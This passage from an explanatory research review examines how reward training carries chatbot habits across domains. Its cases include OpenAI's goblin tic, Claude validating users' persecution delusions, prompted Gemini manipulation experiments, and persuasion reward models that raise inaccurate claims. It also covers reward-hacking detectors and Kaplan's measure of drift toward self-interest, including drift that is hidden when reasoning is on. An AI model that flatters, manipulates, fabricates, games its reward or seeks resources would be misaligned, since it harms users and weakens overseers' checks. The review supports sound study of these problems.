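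The 76.2% measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, and OpenAI does not say how large the preference was. The comparison also does not show that the reward favoured the words themselves, since replies with goblins may have been more playful throughout. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same reply again. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, which suggests that the model had learned something broader than two words. Training may have strengthened a whole playful character, much as training on wrong answers strengthened the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

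OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked how often creatures such as goblins appeared throughout training, with and without that prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy replies mentioning goblins had tripled from 1% to 3%, the share of ordinary replies mentioning them might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

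The Nerdy prompt made goblins far more common from the start, but training increased their frequency by nearly as large a proportion without the prompt as with it. For rare words, equal proportional increases are almost the same as equal increases in log-odds, so this result matches what the earlier toy policy would produce if training had changed only a, the number that raised affection in every mode. This is good evidence of carry-over in a commercial model, although OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

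### How reused outputs spread a habit

The habit may also have reached ordinary conversations through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. OpenAI uses some of the replies that a model writes during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. This can create a loop in which rewarding playful replies, some of which mention goblins, leads the model to write more of them. Some of those replies then become fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them is more inclined to mention goblins before any reward is applied.

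Copying alone would keep a habit at roughly the same level, but the habit grows if the developer is more likely to keep replies that show it. Suppose 1% of replies mention goblins and selection by score keeps these replies twice as often as the rest. Goblins will then appear in about 2% of the fine-tuning examples. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer selects the same way again, the share rises to 3.9%, and after a third round to 7.5%.

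This kind of reuse makes carry-over hard to identify. If fine-tuning examples without the Nerdy prompt contain goblins, the next model learns directly to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, so imitation is enough to explain the behaviour without generalisation from one setting to another.

The parallel rise during training looks more like direct carry-over. If OpenAI measured it within a single run of reinforcement learning, reused examples could explain the initial rate of goblin mentions in ordinary replies, but not the rise. OpenAI does not say whether it did any new fine-tuning during the period it measured. A cleaner experiment would run the same reinforcement learning with and without the Nerdy reward, without reusing any replies as training examples. Fine-tuning a second model on the resulting replies, without the reward, would then show how much copying adds.

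GPT-5.5 comes close to that second model. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. This fits the copying explanation. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have been part of its training too, even though it launched without the personality.

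OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward from its training and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes, we can't tell from a later model without goblins whether the reward or the copied examples mattered more. GPT-5.5 was already too far along for these changes, so OpenAI gave it an extra instruction in Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published a command that turns the instruction off, so anyone can observe the habit, but only OpenAI has the reward scores and training data needed to confirm its cause.

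### Personal conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched production traffic for more serious problems. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with its own, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or did next.

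The researchers sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on every kind of potential. The researchers worked from privacy-preserving summaries and did not read users' conversations without permission.

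Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common and varied greatly with the subject:

| Subject | Share of conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
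| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average across all traffic would look much more reassuring than the figures for personal subjects.

The differences between subjects don't show that Claude behaves worse when the subject changes, because the ratings depend partly on what the user does, such as asking repeatedly who is in the right. Someone who asks for a message to send to a partner also hands over a personal decision, whereas someone who asks for a bug fix usually doesn't. The study therefore shows where harm is most likely to arise, but it can't show whether a habit rewarded in one subject carried over into another.

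When Claude did risk distorting a user's view of reality, it was most often by agreeing with the user. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof. Outright fabrication was much less common, unlike in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment. Users tended to seek Claude's agreement and build on it, so the conversations often escalated.

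These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. On 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus gave the same level as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A difference of one level can change whether a conversation counts as mild or moderate, and so whether it enters the table. In a separate check, the screening step missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

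### Approval from users and from a reward model

Sharma and colleagues examined how people rated such conversations, using about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. It was also above average when a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words and appeared to regret it. Using these ratings as a reward signal would therefore penalise some harm that users recognise, but reward false beliefs that they haven't noticed.

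The comparison doesn't establish that users preferred the harmful replies, because nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. People who seek validation may tend to give higher ratings. Timing could also contribute to the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Those conversations would therefore have above-average ratings even if users were indifferent to the behaviour. Since no month exceeded 83.7%, this could explain a gap of up to about four percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject, but they compared the ratings with an average across all months, which doesn't control for timing.

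The growth in such conversations was fastest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The growth also occurred within the high-risk subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't fully explain it. But it was gradual, and it may have occurred because users became more willing to confide in Claude or because more vulnerable people began leaving ratings. The researchers don't attribute the growth to any model.

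They also ran a controlled test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations ending in a risky request, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to pick the best of one, of two and so on up to 32. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the number of replies to pick from grew.

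All the candidate replies answered the same prompts, so differences between users can't explain this result. The result shows that selection by this reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour on average, at least on artificial prompts chosen for their risk. Choosing from 32 replies produces a drift of at most 2.5 nats, and full training might produce more. Strong preferences in opposite directions may also have cancelled out in the average.

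One published pair of replies shows how broad the "disempowering" category is. A user with a report due has not eaten by one in the afternoon and asks Claude to "just decide for me". The reply classed as disempowering, which the reward model scored 0.84, tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other, scored −0.14, gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. Many people would also prefer the first reply, and giving clear instructions to someone who asks for them is not manipulation in any ordinary sense.

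In a later study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, the subject where it was most common. To reduce it, Anthropic created training data from the situations that had triggered it. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other subjects too. The improvement in other subjects resembles the spread of good habits from Jagadeesh and colleagues' health conversations. However, the two Claude versions may differ in other ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

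The main evidence from both companies comes from their own staff, and no independent team has replicated it. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another developer could apply the same definitions to its own chatbot. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic also let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude usage through its analysis tool. According to Anthropic, Stanford and Oxford each used about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, used about 250,000 coding sessions. Researchers with such access could check the rates by subject, but to find the cause they would also need access to the training rewards and data.

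### Why manipulation is harder to trace than goblins

OpenAI could trace the mentions of goblins because a computer can find a word without understanding the text. The company counted "goblin" in its traffic, compared personalities, picked out replies with and without the word, and searched the fine-tuning data for it. This still took some judgement, because most mentions of frogs in the data turned out to be legitimate.

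No list of words identifies manipulation. "You deserve better than him" may be honest support or unfair pressure, depending on what the man did and what the user wants. An LLM judge therefore has to replace the word search at every step, and when the behaviour is rare, its false flags can outnumber the real cases. For example, if 0.076% of conversations are manipulative, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will flag 760 real cases and about 5,000 false ones per million conversations. If manipulation then rises by 175%, as the use of "goblin" did, total flags will rise by only 23%, an increase that a small change in the judge's error rate could also produce.

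Comparing scores is harder too, because a manipulative reply may also be warmer, longer and more confident than an honest one. Developers can't tell from a higher score which of these qualities is being rewarded. Filtering the training data removes only the manipulative replies that the judge detects, as happened in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

Developers also get less help from users. People noticed the creatures and complained about them, whereas the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average. A user who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot about taking ibuprofen with warfarin sees no odd word to report and may well press thumbs-up.

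## Human studies of persuasion and manipulation across subjects

When a chatbot moves to a new subject, it may keep its persuasive style but lose its influence over people, or it may influence them just as much by other means. Wei and colleagues saw style carry over when their courtroom models kept inventing facts in the role of a nutritionist. To see whether influence carries over, researchers have to measure how real people's beliefs or actions change on more than one subject.

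*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of earlier research, lists three reasons a language model might write persuasively: its pretraining text contained persuasion, its developers rewarded it for persuading people, or it was prompted to. Most studies with human participants use prompts. These studies can show how people respond to a style, but not which style an engagement reward would teach, because the researchers chose the style. Apart from El and Zou's small check of their sales pitches, only one of the human studies described here used a reward learned from people's reactions.

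### One model, three subjects and three countries

The broadest comparison of subjects is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which used only prompts. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants who talked to an AI used Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants began by marking their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, they supported or opposed a reform, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which was stronger but riskier.

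About a third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments for one of the options. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one option. For half of these participants, the model had a "manipulation prompt" with instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had a "plain prompt" with the same goal but instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

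Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, and they measure its propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Wei and colleagues counted some of these cues as acceptable, so the two studies' rates of misconduct aren't comparable. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted as the model urged, compared with people who read the cards. Efficacy includes the effect of honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

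The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Plain prompt | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Public policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| | Finance | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| | Health | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Strengthened their view | Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| | Finance | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| | Health | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
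| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Public policy | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| | Finance | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| | Health | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Committed some of their bonus | Public policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| | Finance | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| | Health | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The first outcome covers people who initially disagreed with the promoted option. The second covers those who were neutral or already leaned towards it, and it requires them to move at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement.

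### Manipulative cues and changed minds

In the public policy conversations, an LLM judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies under the manipulation prompt and 8.8% under the plain prompt, which did not ask for manipulation. The model kept most of its influence under the plain prompt. The share of people who switched sides was only 3.4 percentage points higher under the manipulation prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +9, so a moderate benefit from manipulation is still possible.

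In the other two subjects, the manipulation prompt changed more beliefs than the plain one. The difference was largest in health, where 55.1% of people switched sides compared with 40.7%. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in public policy, where they had validated the judge, so it isn't clear whether manipulation caused the extra influence. The prompt may also have improved the conversations in other ways. Participants in health rated the model's helpfulness 3.16 out of 5 under the manipulation prompt and 2.71 under the plain one. In public policy, where the two prompts had similar effects, the ratings were 4.24 and 4.25.

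The researchers also looked for links between particular cues and outcomes. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. This doesn't show that fear backfires, because a user's resistance may both prompt the model to appeal to fear and keep the user from changing their beliefs. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons.

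The judge's counts are also uncertain, because it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of borderline ones.

In separate conversations with simulated users, the rates of manipulative replies were more than twice as high, at 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation. Misconduct rates measured with simulated audiences, as in the courtroom study, may therefore differ from the same models' rates with people.

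### Whether one subject or country predicts another

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, the odds of switching sides (the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't) were 3.44 times as high under the manipulation prompt as with the cards. They were 2.10 times as high in public policy and 1.42 times as high in health.

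Part of the difference comes from the cards, which in health were reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Without the comparison to the cards, a larger share of people switched sides under the manipulation prompt in health (55.1%) than in public policy (49.1%). These raw rates aren't a fair comparison either, because people probably hold weaker opinions about a supplement they have just heard of than about a national policy. The ranking of the subjects therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up each task.

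Results in one subject didn't predict those in another. In public policy and finance, the plain prompt changed more beliefs than the cards did, but in health it strengthened fewer people's views. A developer who had tested only finance would have badly overestimated the model's influence in health. The model may have had less influence there because its safety training made it stick more closely to its instructions. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health topics.

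Changes in belief didn't reliably lead to action. The manipulation prompt persuaded more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but only 11.0% gave up part of their bonus for a trial supply, compared with 9.7% for the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The products were also invented and the complaints mostly mild, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would decide whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

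Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to take the proposed actions, even though they strengthened their views less often.

These comparisons between countries combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. They show that participants in the three countries responded differently to the tasks, but not that the model's advantage over the cards differed. The policies, funds and payments also varied between countries. A more direct test would compare the model with the cards separately in each country, using the same topics.

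### A reward model for changed opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here with a learned reward. In three experiments covering 707 issues, 76,977 people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a language model.

The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts from a partial conversation how persuasive it will turn out to be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 drafts, and the reward model picked one. As in Chai's app, the persuading model itself didn't change, so the experiment can't test whether habits carry over. The training target also differs from a heart because it records a change in the user's stated opinion instead of approval of a reply.

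GPT-4o had written the replies in the training conversations, so using the reward model on other models' drafts was a response shift. With two Llama models, it still raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. For the smaller one, which has eight billion parameters, the change rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points, with −0.08 in one experiment and 0.80 in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference, which would explain the smaller gain even if the reward model transferred successfully.

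The 707 issues cover a wide range, but the test issues came from the same pool as the training issues. The results therefore don't show how the reward model would perform on an unfamiliar political issue, let alone in medicine or sales.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. It rated 81% of them accurate overall. Three of their comparisons, in percentage points, were:

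| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama with and without fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model led to a small increase in inaccurate claims, about two more per hundred. The accuracy gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger and came from OpenAI's training, whose details aren't public. Copying successful conversations improved accuracy without clearly improving persuasion, so how the developer uses the same kind of data also matters.

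The lower accuracy may be a side effect of making more claims. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. To test whether falsehood itself helps, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. It didn't become more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points. Still, the result differs from the courtroom experiment, where false information was closely linked to the beliefs of a juror who was told to trust the prosecutor's evidence.

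The inaccuracy could matter even as a side effect. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

### From opinions to petitions, donations and purchases

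Models changed the most political opinions in these experiments when prompted to provide facts and evidence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether the same style also gets people to act. They prompted models to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight causes, each with a real petition to sign.

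Their second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective way to get signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points over a neutral conversation, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. A reward model trained on changes in opinion might therefore reward a style that is relatively poor at producing action.

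Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.18. With only eight points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so we can't conclude from this figure alone that the two are unrelated. Another analysis found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did, which helps explain why a strategy's effect on support might not predict its effect on signing.

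*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models shifted political opinions more than people did on all ten UK policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers restricted a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

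The same team then gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a human canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage over people therefore extended from opinions to donations. But the researchers had changed its prompt, replacing facts about a political issue with facts about what a donation achieves. A model trained only to change political opinions might not adapt its style to the new task as this one did.

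Measured influence also depended on the outcome in a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. People chose a sponsored title 22.4% of the time with a search engine that ranked those titles near the top, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer users noticed the promotion, but the share choosing a sponsored title fell to 40.7%. The researchers also tested whether people valued their book more than a dollar by offering to swap one for the other, and the share who kept the book did not clearly differ between conditions.

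Persuasive effects can also fade with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A reward model trained on opinions recorded immediately after a chat would mostly learn to predict changes that don't last, and its labels wouldn't show which arguments have a lasting effect.

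## How shifts are detected and measured

Few developers can recruit thousands of people every time they retrain a chatbot, so most checks use stored text, other models or the chatbot's own internal activity. The checks that need the fewest resources test the reward model before anyone trains a policy with it.

### Accuracy and calibration in each domain

Suppose the companion-chat company asks pharmacists to pick the better reply in 100 pairs of medical answers, so that it can test its reward model's accuracy and calibration there. For calibration, it can use the weighted average gap from LeVine and colleagues' tests:

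calibration error = Σ (n / N) · |confidence − accuracy|

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of pairs in a bin and N is the number of pairs in all. Say, with invented numbers, that the reward model is 60% confident on 60 of the medical pairs and gets 33 of them right (55%). On the other 40 it is 90% confident and gets 24 right (60%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 15 percentage points.

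The company has to measure this error separately for each domain. If it also has 900 pairs from companion chat, half at each level of confidence, and the reward model gets 62% of one half and 88% of the other right, the error for companion chat is 2 points. Pooling all 1,000 pairs gives an error of 2.7 points, which almost hides the problem in medicine.

A reward model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. One that always scores both replies equally is 50% confident and right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, when LeVine and colleagues scrambled replies heavily, calibration improved while accuracy fell. Calibration error should therefore be reported alongside accuracy, and measuring either requires enough labels. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 57% has a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 67%, so the company couldn't rule out that the model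 does no better than chance.

### Disagreement among several reward models

Expert labels are expensive and cover only the replies the experts saw. A developer can get a warning without them by training several reward models and watching where their scores diverge. If five models give a reply 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Scores of 3.5, 0.2, 1.9, 2.8 and 1.6 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.12, which suggests that the training data didn't determine how to score the reply. This comparison requires the models' scores to share a zero point, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores.

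In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the training source, the 25 models had nearly identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 drafts, they chose different drafts more than half the time. As a policy was trained against one of the reward models, the rankings from all 25 diverged further, especially when the drift penalty was small.

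Disagreement among reward models responds to a shift caused by training, but it missed several failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found by reading the output. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. Summaries doubled in length in one task and stopped including numbers in another. All the reward models in the group scored these changes favorably, so disagreement between them did not reveal the failures.

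Earlier evidence suggests that groups of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data. Five reward models trained on companion chat might all have learned to reward warmth. They would then all score a soothing answer about warfarin above a dry warning, and a developer would mistake their shared error for certainty.

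### Distance from familiar text

Another approach ignores the scores' quality and asks how unusual the text is. LeVine and colleagues tried a measure that needs only the reward model's two scores for a pair:

energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Higher energy is supposed to indicate less familiar text. In a test on the translated summaries, the energy measure compared one ordinary and one shifted prompt-reply pair at a time. It ranked them correctly 73% of the time when the replies were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the measure misclassified 60% to 72% of the other group.

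The formula treats low-energy text as familiar, and text with high scores has low energy. This is a weakness in engagement training, because a policy that learns to exploit the reward model will produce text that looks more and more familiar.

A reward model's internal representation of the text contains more information than its score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, record the representations of the starting model's replies and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how the numbers vary together. They then measure how far a new reply's representation s lies from that cloud:

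D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reply is from the mean in units of the usual variation. Suppose a representation has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A reply 2 units from the mean on the first feature has a D of 1, while a reply 2 units from the mean on the second has a D of 4. If the reference replies follow a bell curve, 61% of them lie further out than the first reply and 0.03% lie further out than the second. Miao and colleagues flag replies that lie further out than 99% of the reference replies, and use the share flagged to measure how severe the reward hacking is.

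Miao and colleagues checked this distance measure against GPT-4, which labelled replies as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked replies lay much further out than normal ones. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged replies stayed low at first and then rose sharply. However, the distances were measured inside a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In an ordinary reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked replies, so a developer can't simply add this method to an existing system.

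Distance also doesn't measure whether unfamiliar text is bad. A correct answer about warfarin and a wrong one would both lie far from a cluster of companion replies. Distance can miss bad text, too. If a policy starts to flatter three times as often, but each flattering reply resembles some that the starting model already wrote, no single reply is an outlier.

### A second reward model on different data

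A developer can also train the policy with one reward model and measure it with another that is kept out of training. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. As the policy trained on one of these models, both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy drifted. In a live product, Meta's version 12 scored highest on the main reward model but poorly on one trained on internal traffic.

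The check is more useful when the two models differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less over-optimisation when they judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when they used a general language model that had never seen those preferences. Bai's two reward models also shared their pretraining data, which may have hidden part of the gap. Models trained on two halves of the same collection of hearts would both learn that sympathetic replies earn hearts, so for the medical test, the company would do better to train the second model on pharmacists' judgements.

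### The same prompts before and after training

None of these alarms can detect whether behavior carries over to other domains, so the developer also has to test the policy itself by running the same prompts before and after training, both in the rewarded domain and in others.

This example uses invented numbers for the share of replies that flatter the user. The last column is for a copy of the model trained the same amount on the same prompts, but with a reward unrelated to tone.

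| | Before training | After engagement training | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chat (rewarded) | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Medical answers (unrewarded) | 4% | 9% | 6% |

How much of a shift appears to carry over to a new domain depends on the scale used to measure it. Engagement training raised flattery from 10% to 30% in companion chat and from 4% to 9% in medicine. The increase in medicine was 25% as large as the one in companion chat when measured in percentage points (5 versus 20), 63% as large in relative terms (125% versus 200%), and 64% as large in log-odds (0.86 versus 1.35).

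Both answers are valid. The absolute figure is more useful for judging harm because it counts the extra flattering answers, here five for every hundred medical questions, while the relative figures are more useful for understanding the mechanism. In the toy policy described earlier, changing the number shared by all domains raises the log-odds equally everywhere but adds few percentage points where a behaviour is initially rare. OpenAI used this kind of relative measure when it compared goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt.

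The control copy is a better baseline for measuring the reward's effect than the unrewarded domain, medicine. Subtracting the control copy's 2-point increase in each domain leaves an effect of 18 points in companion chat (20 − 2) and 3 in medicine (5 − 2), and lowers the absolute carry-over from 25% to 17%. Difference-in-differences, a method economists use to evaluate policies, would normally use medicine to estimate what would have happened without the reward, and treat the 15-point difference between the two domains' increases as the reward's effect. This assumes that the reward did not affect medicine, which is in doubt here.

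*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why it matters to include a control model fine-tuned on correct advice. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on harmful or correct medical advice. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%, and the version trained only on correct advice refused 79%. About a third of the drop from 87% to 62% may therefore have come from fine-tuning itself. However, the test used only 35 requests, and the difference between the original and the correct-advice version was within the noise.

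### How large a sample it takes

With 200 medical replies from each version, the 95% confidence interval for a rise from 4% to 9% runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points. Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a developer needs roughly 23,500 replies from each version. A test with 1,000 replies will probably contain at most one or two cases.

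Kaplan had each version of a model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ only by chance. For questions about whether the model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needs, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. Without such a test, a reported shift of that size may be noise.

He also states the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. For his 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, this was about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the good answer and 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same question helps less, because a model's answers to them tend to agree.

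An average over many traits can hide a shift in one. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits didn't change, although self-interest clearly did.

The setting in which the model runs can hide even more. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, or answer at once. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data and tested the same models both ways. The self-interest figures are changes in the share of good answers, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice:

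| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A developer who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have passed it. If an operator later turned reasoning off to save money, the same model would give harmful answers to about two in five medical questions. Kaplan found that replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide some of the shift, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. He studied small models trained to imitate bad advice, and models trained with an engagement reward might behave differently, but testing a chatbot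 in every mode users will see takes little effort.

### Word counts and LLM judges

A person or an automated judge still has to decide which replies count as flattering, but a program can count simple features such as emojis, list formats or the word "bye", with an error rate that stays the same from one version to the next. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policy's counts with those for preferred and rejected replies in the training data. If half of the policy's outputs are lists but lists are no more common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones, the developer knows that optimisation has amplified a feature the raters didn't favour. This method misses any feature that nobody thought to count.

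To detect flattery or pressure, developers mostly use an LLM judge with a written list of strategies. The judge's verdicts depend on what the list includes. For example, Wei and colleagues' list of 11 misaligned strategies left out appeals to fear and guilt, which Google DeepMind's researchers counted as manipulative.

The judge's mistakes affect a comparison less than an absolute rate. Kaplan argues that a blind spot or bias cancels out if it is the same before and after training, unless the change falls entirely within the blind spot. This is right for a constant error, but a judge that misses cases also shrinks the change it measures. If it catches 70% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the invented rates of 10% and 30% in companion chat become 11.5% and 24.5%, and those of 4% and 9% in medicine become 7.6% and about 10.9%. The measured rise in companion chat is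 then 13 points instead of 20. The absolute carry-over is still 25%, because both rises shrink in proportion. The relative carry-over drops from 63% to 38%, because false flags inflate the low starting rate in medicine.

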